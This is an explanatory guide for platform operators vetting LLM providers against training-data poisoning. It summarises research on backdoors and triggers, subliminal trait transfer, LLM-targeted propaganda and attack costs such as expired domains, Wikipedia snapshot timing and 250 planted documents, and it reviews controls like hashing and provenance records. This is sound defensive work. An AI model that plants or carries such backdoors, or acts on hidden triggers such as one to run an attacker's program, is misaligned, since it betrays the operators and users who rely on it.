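# Vetting third-party language model providers for controls against training-data tampering

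## What a platform operator is vetting when it vets a model provider

Many companies sell products built on a large language model that another company trained. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and its behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *model provider* is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and the *platform operator* is the organisation that builds a product on it but had no part in the training. Vetting the provider means finding out whether someone could have corrupted the training data and, as far as anyone can tell, whether someone did.

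Training data comes from sources outside both companies, including web pages, licensed archives, public datasets and contractors who write or grade example answers. The provider collects and cleans the data, trains a model on it and passes the model to the operator, who makes it available to users. The chain can include more than one provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) define the role to include anyone who develops, trains and distributes "foundational or fine-tuned" models, so it also covers a firm that adapts and distributes another firm's model. Each extra link makes it harder to establish *provenance*, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) lists this difficulty among the problems with third-party models, along with the difficulty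 of saying which organisation is accountable for what.

Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the provider has the model predict words across an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. Nobody reads all of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller, chosen collection, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or adapts it to a specialty. The collection includes example answers and people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

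The operator then gets the model in one of two ways. A *hosted model* runs on the machines of the provider or a cloud company. The operator sends text and gets text back but has no access to the weights, and the provider can change the model behind the interface. An *open-weight model* has weights that anybody can download, so the operator can run it on its own machines, inspect it, retrain it, and keep the same file for as long as it likes. Providers that release the weights don't necessarily release the training data, so the operator may not know which documents the model was trained on.

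Take an invented operator, Merrow, which sells software to property managers. Merrow wants to add an assistant that reads tenants' emails, drafts replies and books repairs with outside contractors, up to a spending limit. It has two candidates, also invented. Halden offers a hosted model, along with a contract, a sales team and security staff who answer questionnaires. Orrin, a lab of about forty people, publishes an open-weight model on a public repository with a short description of how it trained the model. Merrow would run Orrin's model on rented machines and fine-tune it on four years of its own correspondence. (Which one Merrow picks depends partly on contract terms and legal duties, and waits until those have had their turn.)

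The risk to Merrow is fairly mundane. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications, includes a scenario in which an attacker poisons public datasets so that models fine-tuned on them subtly favour certain companies. Merrow's assistant could, for example, send repair jobs to one contractor whenever a tenant's email contains a particular phrase. Behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input appears is called a *backdoor*, and that input is the *trigger*.

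### Why Merrow's own security does not help much

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, maintains a catalogue of AI risks. Its members include Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to CIO Dive. One entry in the catalogue covers tampering with a foundational model, meaning a general-purpose model on which others build, when an outside vendor supplies it as a service. The supply chain it describes includes training data, pretrained weights, fine-tuning datasets, updates and retraining processes, as well as processor firmware, operating systems, cloud software and machine-learning libraries. A compromise in any of these reaches customers "even if they have robust controls in their own environments".

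Suppose Merrow encrypts its data, patches its servers, limits what its staff can open and logs what they do. These measures keep intruders out, but a backdoor arrives in the model Merrow bought, inside the same weights that produce the useful answers. Merrow's logs therefore show no break-in, and a malware scanner may find nothing to flag. Content filters are not much better at catching a backdoor. A July 2026 briefing for Nigerian businesses on the legal-commentary site Mondaq points out that many such safeguards act on a model's inputs or outputs, while poisoning happens earlier, in training. If the backdoor steers a booking for a real leak to a real contractor, the output looks like any other booking, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect.

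The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly warns small organisations that a business that connects a hosted model to its internal data may inherit any weaknesses in the provider's monitoring, patching or access control.

The operator can still limit the damage from tampering. Merrow's spending limit caps the loss from a crooked booking whatever the cause, and NIST likewise recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that bad outputs do less harm. But these measures do not reveal whether tampering has occurred.

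So Merrow has to examine the provider, and it has two questions to answer that are easily confused. One is whether the provider has good controls, a *control* being any rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or repair tampering. The other is whether this particular model is free of tampering. An answer to one is weak evidence about the other. Halden may have had excellent controls since March but be selling a model trained on data it gathered the year before, and Orrin may have almost no controls but never have attracted an attacker. A control can also look sound when it is inspected and lapse a week later, so auditors distinguish whether its design was good from its *operating effectiveness*, which is whether it actually worked over a period.

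### What counts as training-data tampering

*Training-data tampering* means maliciously adding, altering or removing training data to change a model's behaviour. Researchers call it data poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. "Training data" here means everything the model learns from at any stage, including the human judgments used in fine-tuning.

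It also makes sense to count changes to the proportions of data sources as tampering. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) gives the example of a provider that draws 80% of its text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone could secretly raise the forum share without altering any document, and the effect on the model would be much the same as adding thousands of extra copies of the forum posts.

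Several neighbouring problems fall outside the definition, and they call for different checks.

*Altered weights.* An attacker can leave the data alone and edit the finished model, which NIST calls model poisoning. Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, names poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as separate dangers. The researchers told Help Net Security that reliably detecting edited weights depends on comparing the model with the unmodified original, but when the training data has been tampered with, there may be no clean original to compare against. Merrow could confirm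 that its copy of Orrin's model exactly matches the one Orrin released, but that check would not show whether the training data was clean.

Tampering with a model's weights can overlap with tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker may download a sound model, alter its weights by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, and upload the result under a trustworthy-looking name. It is therefore useful for Merrow to treat whoever did the last round of training as a provider, and to vet them.

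*Prompt injection* happens after training. An attacker puts instructions into text that the finished model will read while it works, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the operator's. For example, a tenant might hide an instruction to the assistant in an emailed complaint about a boiler. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and it ends once the email is no longer in the model's input. Merrow is largely responsible for defending against prompt injection, and Halden's controls on its training data do little to prevent it.

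*Poor data quality* can produce equally bad answers without an attacker. Mondaq uses "poisoning" only for deliberate manipulation and treats stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled data separately, on the grounds that the investigation, legal analysis and repair all differ.

Buyers commonly ask AI vendors whether they train on customer data, which is a good question about confidentiality. OWASP is concerned that unclear terms can let a provider train on an application's sensitive data, which the model may later reveal. A no from Halden would reassure Merrow's tenants about this, but Merrow still wouldn't know who could have interfered with the data Halden did use. A yes would have some bearing on tampering, because a provider that trains on its customers' conversations lets every customer contribute training data. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, less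 than 24 hours after launching it in 2016, and NIST lists it among the real-world cases of poisoning.

### Cases that strain the definition

Propaganda written for machines is the case most in the news. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The files contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and sham think tanks, meant to shape both people's understanding of politics and chatbots' answers about it. One plan, for Germany, involved 200,000 web pages and the monthly "training" of six AI platforms on doctored articles, according to *Росія намагалася маніпулювати відповідями ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Fakty. The American Sunlight Project named this practice LLM grooming, and its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*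 uses the term for mass-producing false narratives online to manipulate what language models write. The group's main example is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which publishes more than three million articles a year. Israel has also funded such work. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israel-funded think tank that publishes large numbers of AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up.

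This is attempted tampering when the aim is to get false material into training data. It is much less clear whether it has succeeded against a given model, because the best measurements are of which sources assistants cite. Many assistants now search the web while composing an answer, so they can cite a propaganda page that was never in their training data. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. They found that answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most led to openly Russian state media and institutions.

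Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with two models repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers in ten. That study sought out topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its figure is a poor guide to ordinary questions. The Latvian study found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, which is evidence against gaps in coverage being the main cause. Both studies concern retrieval. A propagandist's claim in a model's answer does not show that anyone tampered with the model, although the page a search tool fetches today may well be in next year's training data.

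The word "malicious" also needs defining. Deception about the source seems the most workable test, though it will not settle every case. By that test, a ministry that publishes its views under its own name and hopes chatbots pick them up is doing public relations, while a fake think tank would count as malicious because it hides who is speaking.

A slant that the provider's government requires is harder to classify. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, an article on the Czech portal Centrum.cz, reports that Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, backed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers. The figure doesn't show whether a law, the training data, a hidden instruction or live retrieval was responsible. If a provider did skew its training data on official orders, it deliberately altered the data to change the model's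 behaviour, but people will disagree about whether that is malicious. The provider's controls will never flag the change, because the provider authorised it. An operator can decide whether to accept a slant that the provider discloses, but it should treat a provider that conceals one as tampering with its own model.

Unintended bias falls outside the definition of tampering, but it can be impossible to tell the two apart from the outside. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes a software engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine, and all three showed occupied Crimea in Russia's colours. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a widely used free map database that lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty. Lautman is sure that none of it was an accident, but the label alone doesn't establish that. The maps would look the same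 whether the database's maintainers were simply recording who controls the territory, which is a data-quality problem, or somebody placed the label there to mislead the software downstream, which is tampering. Only the history of the data can distinguish the two, which is a large part of why an operator asks a provider for records as well as test results.

### Who is assumed to be attacking

How much those records are worth depends on whom the operator suspects.

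Most published research assumes an honest provider under attack from others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an outsider can slip a small amount of text into the pretraining data and do nothing else, and that all the developer's later training is clean. The backdoor survived that later training, and ordinary tests of the models' abilities did not reveal it. The outsider doesn't need much material either. In one experiment, recounted in ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, 250 documents were enough. An honest provider wants what the operator wants, so its answers are worth having, but they can still be wrong. Halden can truthfully say that it knows of no tampering and be selling a tampered model.

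The other assumption is that the provider, or someone on its staff, is doing the tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that anyone with write access to the data storage could make subtle changes to the training data. Rules that require a second person to approve each change can stop a rogue employee, and the company's records may still be sound if that employee had no way to edit them. But a company that tampers on purpose can waive its own rules and falsify its records.

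Merrow will receive much the same paperwork in either case. Halden might supply a *bill of materials*, a structured list of the models, datasets and software that make up its system, and an *attestation*, a statement about a model, dataset or process that a named party signs and others can check. If Halden is honest, Merrow can learn from these where outsiders could have got in and what Halden did about it. If Halden is the one tampering, its signature proves only that Halden made the statement, so Merrow needs evidence that Halden could not have made up, either from independent checks or from tests Merrow runs itself. Orrin's open weights give Merrow far more to test but no better view of what Orrin's staff did to the data.

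## How training data is tampered with, and how little it takes

The easiest way to tamper with Halden's training data is to plant text on the public web before Halden collects it. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker's main difficulty is getting a page collected and past Halden's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in comment sections would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran these through a public cleaning pipeline. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for length, language and quality.

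Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one in 750 attempts. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final collection would have to post on around 190,000 pages, which a spam bot could realistically do. The true success rate may be lower, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and some sites block bots in ways a saved page doesn't show. The rate also depends on the route, and text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data at all, because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

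Attackers can tamper with training data through Wikipedia, even though volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that articles were copied into the snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Moderators would soon fix the live page, but the snapshot would keep the bad version.

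### Shared datasets, contractors and users

Carlini and colleagues also estimated the price of an attack on shared datasets. Some of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, because storing the content itself would cost too much or infringe copyright. Anyone who uses the list downloads the content, perhaps years later, from whoever owns each address by then. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, by spending $60 on expired domain names. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were generally cheaper to corrupt because more of their domains had expired.

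These prices are out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and those of six of the ten datasets added checks that the downloaded content matches the original. A provider that trained on an old copy may have downloaded it without these checks, so it is worth asking when it was downloaded.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target, and fewer people can reach it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor who supplies it. They add that researchers have studied the practicalities of this much less than those of poisoning the web.

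The evidence on what a dishonest contractor could achieve is better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, by Wang and colleagues, a malicious annotator marked the worse of two answers as the better one, and the resulting model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word. In the other, by Wan and colleagues, about 100 planted examples spread over many tasks made a fine-tuned model fail on any input containing the phrase "Joe Biden".

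Users are in a similar position to those annotators if a provider trains on their ratings or conversations. Merrow would give outsiders a similar opening by fine-tuning Orrin's model on its own correspondence, since tenants and repair contractors wrote much of it. But Merrow's staff wrote the replies that the model would learn to imitate, which makes it harder for an outsider to plant a particular response.

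### Synthetic data

Providers also train models on text that other models wrote (synthetic data). This text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, so it may not be safer than text from the web, even though the provider knows its source and can filter it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, developed the same preference after training on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's summary, the traits were simple and the mechanism is still unclear.

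The effect, called subliminal learning, also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, and after strict filtering for faithful paraphrases. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that neutral-looking text can pass on a targeted social bias, most clearly in open-ended writing and when the teacher and student are well matched.

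That last condition would limit the danger, but it doesn't seem to always hold. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed hidden preferences between models from different companies. They instructed a Google Gemma model to favour, for example, the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They then filtered out every reference to the country that they could detect and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on what remained, and it developed the same preference. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods they tried reliably stopped the attack, even though some assumed a defender who knew exactly how it worked.

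Researchers still disagree about how general these results are. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Merrow should still ask Orrin which models wrote its synthetic data. A lab of forty people may well have used a larger company's model, and according to these results, reading the text would not reveal which of that model's traits were passed on with it.

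### Write access inside the provider

An employee who can write to the data store can tamper with the data directly. Insiders can also remove data, which outsiders mostly can't. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a participant in a legal-model project who withholds every document about one statute. The finished model handles questions about that statute badly, and a reviewer who reads the remaining documents will find nothing wrong with any of them.

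Every script that filters, translates or reformats the data also has write access to it, and the provider may not have written the script. Carlini and colleagues mention that people who train on web datasets often download them with a tool that a third party maintains. Whoever controls such a tool could alter the data as it downloads.

### How a planted association becomes a backdoor

During training, a model predicts the next token across a batch of text, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more likely. If the same kind of text always follows a certain phrase, the model learns to link the two, just as it learns that "sincerely" tends to follow "Yours" at the end of a letter. A backdoor is the same kind of link, learned from documents an attacker wrote.

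The link does little harm to the model's other behavior. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the link. This may be why adding more clean data did so little to weaken the backdoor in the experiments below. Testers rarely type the trigger either, so they see a model that behaves normally.

Many experiments use a strange string of characters as the trigger, which a filter can search for, but other triggers look normal. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, and the backdoor also fired on paths that appeared nowhere in the planted text. Abbas and colleagues used African American Vernacular English as the trigger by adding prompts in that dialect, paired with toxic answers, to a fine-tuning set. When the planted examples made up 1% of a set of about 4,000, a small Llama model's answers to that dialect became markedly more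 toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. In Merrow's case, a backdoor like this could make the assistant treat tenants differently according to how they write.

Some planted behaviour has no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues taught models to favour one product over a rival whenever anyone asked for a comparison. Such a bias reaches every user who asks about the topic, so it is more useful to a dishonest advertiser than one that needs a trigger. It is also easier to notice, because a tester can find it without knowing a secret phrase.

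### Souly and colleagues' 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, mostly assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. In a trillion-token dataset, that is a billion tokens of planted text, so large models looked fairly safe because they were trained on so much data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data.

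The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each set. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. Eight combinations of model size and training set, three quantities of planted documents and three runs of each made 72 models in total.

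The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of its output. Perplexity is, loosely, one divided by the probability that a language model assigns to a typical token of a text. Sensible prose has low perplexity, while a perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had about a 1% chance of appearing. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had noticeably broken down.

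With 250 planted documents, the attack worked on every size of model and raised perplexity by more than 200. It also worked with 500 documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter model given the standard amount, but this did not protect it. Its 250 planted documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

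They found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, from a point partway through its original training, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, although the attack needed somewhat more of them when they were bunched together.

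The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples required. They also planted the German-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 planted examples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the equation they fitted to these results, the number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows at all. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more. The number needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the settings they tried.

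These are simple behaviours, and today's largest models have far more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. In at least one kind of attack, success also depended on the share of planted examples rather than their number. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture in their synthetic data, 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because a general preference has no rare trigger to separate it from the clean examples, so training on those examples can weaken it.

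### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Some of the training a model goes through after pretraining can gradually remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor in Pythia. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they couldn't determine why. When they put all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

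Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor fastest. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say that their backdoors did not survive it. A provider can train a model this way only if it has some idea of what the attacker planted.

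Zhang and colleagues' results fit that explanation. They planted four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion weights by tampering with 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models into chatbots. Three behaviours survived: writing gibberish, revealing the contents of a prompt, and favouring particular products or false claims. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was tampered with. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. Ordinary safety training is designed to remove that behaviour, but not a preference for particular products.

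More recent work has tested more dangerous behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, the 4-billion model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion model. With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion model's rate was only 10.5%.

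These attacks needed far more material than Souly's. Hu and colleagues put 0.1% of the data at about 500,000 documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is still a working backdoor, and an attacker who can try it on thousands of users may not need better odds. But it took ten times as many documents as Souly's 250 and was much less reliable, so Merrow should not assume that 250 documents are enough to plant whatever behaviour an attacker wants.

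It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted preferences, such as one car maker over another, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted effect, while the two largest kept under 15%. The two groups planted different things, measured them differently, and used only models that are small by current standards, so neither result can safely be used to predict what would happen in a model of Halden's size.

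Merrow would be fine-tuning Orrin's model, so it has a more direct interest in whether a backdoor already in a model survives fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors planted through poisoned web pages. At first the trigger worked every time. After clean fine-tuning on software tasks, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time respectively. Reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for completing tasks, then barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%.

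An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor beforehand to help it survive later training. When the researchers did this to the 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, the trigger still worked 76% of the time after both stages. Merrow's fine-tuning would probably weaken a backdoor in Orrin's model, but Merrow couldn't count on it to remove one.

### What a spot check would find

Halden may well tell Merrow that its staff spot-check the training data. How much comfort this offers depends on the size of the sample, and Souly and colleagues' figures are enough for a rough calculation. Their planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document in the 260-billion-token collection were that long, there would be about 155 million documents, 250 of them planted. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one planted document is

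1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^*n*

A sample of 100,000 documents has about a 15% chance of including at least one that has been tampered with. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the provider would need to check about 1.85 million documents. At thirty seconds per document, this would take one person between seven and eight years of full-time reading.

The odds could easily be worse for real collections. If documents were half as long on average, there would be twice as many, and the check of 100,000 would succeed only about 8% of the time. For the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate NIST cites, the chance would be under half a percent, although nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor at that scale.

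The calculations also depend on the reviewer recognising a planted document on sight. Gibberish after a strange phrase would probably stand out, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like routine technical notes, and a tired reviewer could easily pass one. With subliminal learning, there may be no visible sign of tampering in the data.

Spot checks work better against bulk tampering. If 0.1% of the documents were planted, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Spot checks also suit fine-tuning data better, because those datasets are much smaller. If 100 of 10,000 examples were planted, a random sample of 300 would give the same 95% chance, and a determined provider could read the whole set.

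Merrow should therefore ask Halden how many documents its staff checked, which datasets they came from and what the reviewers looked for. A sample of 300 is a reasonable check on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, but the same sample from the 155 million documents above would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including a planted one.

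## Controls a provider can place on its training data

Spot checks are one of several controls that act at different points between a page's publication and the end of training. Suppose that last winter an attacker posted several thousand pages of invented property-management correspondence, in which a certain phrase in a tenant's email always led to the same repair contractor. Halden's crawler collected the pages in February. On 3 March Halden froze the collection and computed its *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the data changes. When Halden trained its model in May, the hash still matched. This showed that nobody had changed the data since 3 March, but the attacker's pages were already in it by then.

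The main detailed standard for controls on training data is the AI Controls Matrix, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Version 1.1 came out in June 2026. Three of its controls deal directly with tampering. DSP-20 covers provenance, DSP-21 covers preventing and detecting poisoning, and DSP-23 covers integrity checks. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists 14 audit steps for DSP-20, 10 for DSP-21 and 8 for DSP-23, and the companion implementation guide describes what providers should build. Merrow could use the audit steps as a checklist, although some would be hard for any provider to fail.

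### Vetting sources and suppliers

To vet its training data, a provider first lists every source, including public datasets and contractors. For each source, it finds out who controls it and who can add or change data, examines a sample, and records who approved it. A provider that does this properly will reject an unofficial copy of a dataset, or a contractor that can't say who wrote its example answers.

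It works less well on the open web. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, calls ad hoc judgments about which domains to trust insufficient for web-crawled data. The agencies recommend looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer might accept an image's caption only if the same pairing appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to plant it on many. This could have kept out the February pages if they were all on one site. It would do less against an operation as large as the Pravda network, and it would discard true information that only one site carries.

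The NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it. Orrin may well have used it anyway, so Merrow should ask who checked it, Orrin's own staff or the dataset's publisher.

The agencies repeat an estimate that attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits to its snapshots. They want Wikipedia to copy articles into snapshots in a random order, or to hold edits back until volunteers have reviewed them. A model provider can't make either change, but it can use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

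The problem with contractors is dishonesty. A provider can check for it by giving the same item to several annotators who don't know each other and looking into their disagreements. The Cloud Security Alliance asks providers to make sure that the people who label data know the subject and have been trained for the task. That will catch incompetent annotators, but it is a weaker check on dishonesty because a dishonest annotator may know the subject very well.

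### Provenance records

A provenance record begins when the crawler saves a page. The provider notes the page's address, the time and the software that fetched it, and adds an entry whenever a script cleans, translates or shortens the text. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not delete them, with a cryptographic signature so that nobody can secretly rewrite the history.

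Such a record helps a provider trace tampered data after it is discovered, but does not keep it out. The entries for the February pages would be accurate and would look like millions of others. If a researcher reports one of the pages in September, Halden can look up everything it collected from the same sites, find the dataset versions that contain that material, and list the models it trained on those versions. Without the record, Halden would have to search billions of words for text that it could only partly describe.

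The record also does not cover what happened to a page before Halden collected it. In supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation, but says they are still in development.

An assessor can test much of DSP-20 by tracing data from its source to the models trained on it. Merrow's assessor could pick twenty documents from Halden's training set and ask for the source and processing history of each, then pick a released model and ask which version of the dataset went into it. Several of the 14 steps support this by calling for documented sources, a record of every transformation, auditable logs and version control that connects datasets to models. If Halden can't trace three of the twenty documents, it has clearly failed. Another step has the auditor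 verify that "processes address challenges related to" scale, privacy risks and complex data, a requirement that almost any process would satisfy.

Another step has the auditor verify that the provider securely deletes datasets once their retention period ends, which could hinder an investigation. Deletion makes sense for personal data, but a provider that deletes a training set while it is still selling the model can no longer search that set for planted text. Merrow should ask how long Halden keeps its training data, and whether it keeps the hashes and provenance entries longer.

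### Frozen and hashed versions

To freeze a dataset, the provider stops all changes to it and computes a hash of each file. It stores the hashes where people who can edit the data can't access them, and computes them again just before training. If a file's hash differs, the file has changed. The NSA recommends a similar check for signed databases when a training run opens them. If a database fails, the NSA says the provider should abort the run and audit the whole database.

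Checking files against previously recorded hashes catches later edits by an employee, as well as accidental corruption. Hashes can also defeat the expired-domain attack, provided that whoever compiled the list of web addresses recorded a hash of each item at the time. Anyone who downloads the dataset later can then discard items that no longer match. This also removes some harmless pages that their owners have updated, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

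The Australian Signals Directorate warns that hashes and signatures only compare data with its source, so they miss changes made before publication. The NSA points out that web crawls have no original, curated version to hash. Web pages can also change completely between visits for innocent reasons, so a large change is only weak evidence of tampering.

Merrow should therefore ask Halden when it took the first hash. If Halden hashed the pages as the crawler saved them, it can later rerun its cleaning scripts and check that they produce the same collection. If it hashed only the finished collection, a tampered script could have altered the data before the first hash, and every later check would still pass.

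Merrow should also ask whether the frozen version includes the settings that determine how often training draws on each source, because somebody could raise the share of forum posts without altering a file. The Cloud Security Alliance asks providers to link each dataset version to its training configuration.

DSP-23 is the control that most clearly covers these measures. The implementation guide calls for hash checks throughout the data's life, but the eight audit steps don't mention them. The steps cover traceable sources, logged changes, automated monitoring, access controls, encryption, version control, staff training and procedures for dealing with integrity problems. An auditor who followed only these steps could pass a provider that had never hashed any data. The step on procedures is the most useful because the auditor has to verify that staff follow them as well as that they exist.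 Merrow's assessor could ask about the last integrity problem and read the record of what staff did about it.

The NSA suggests that buyers ask providers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". Halden could honestly certify this even with the February pages in its training set, because it doesn't know about them.

### Write access and the second approver

A provider can let staff read the dataset but not change it directly. An engineer who wants a change submits a request explaining the reason, a colleague reviews it, and software makes the change and records both names. A dishonest employee can then tamper with the data only if the reviewer colludes or is careless. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an approval process for any modification, and the NSA recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision.

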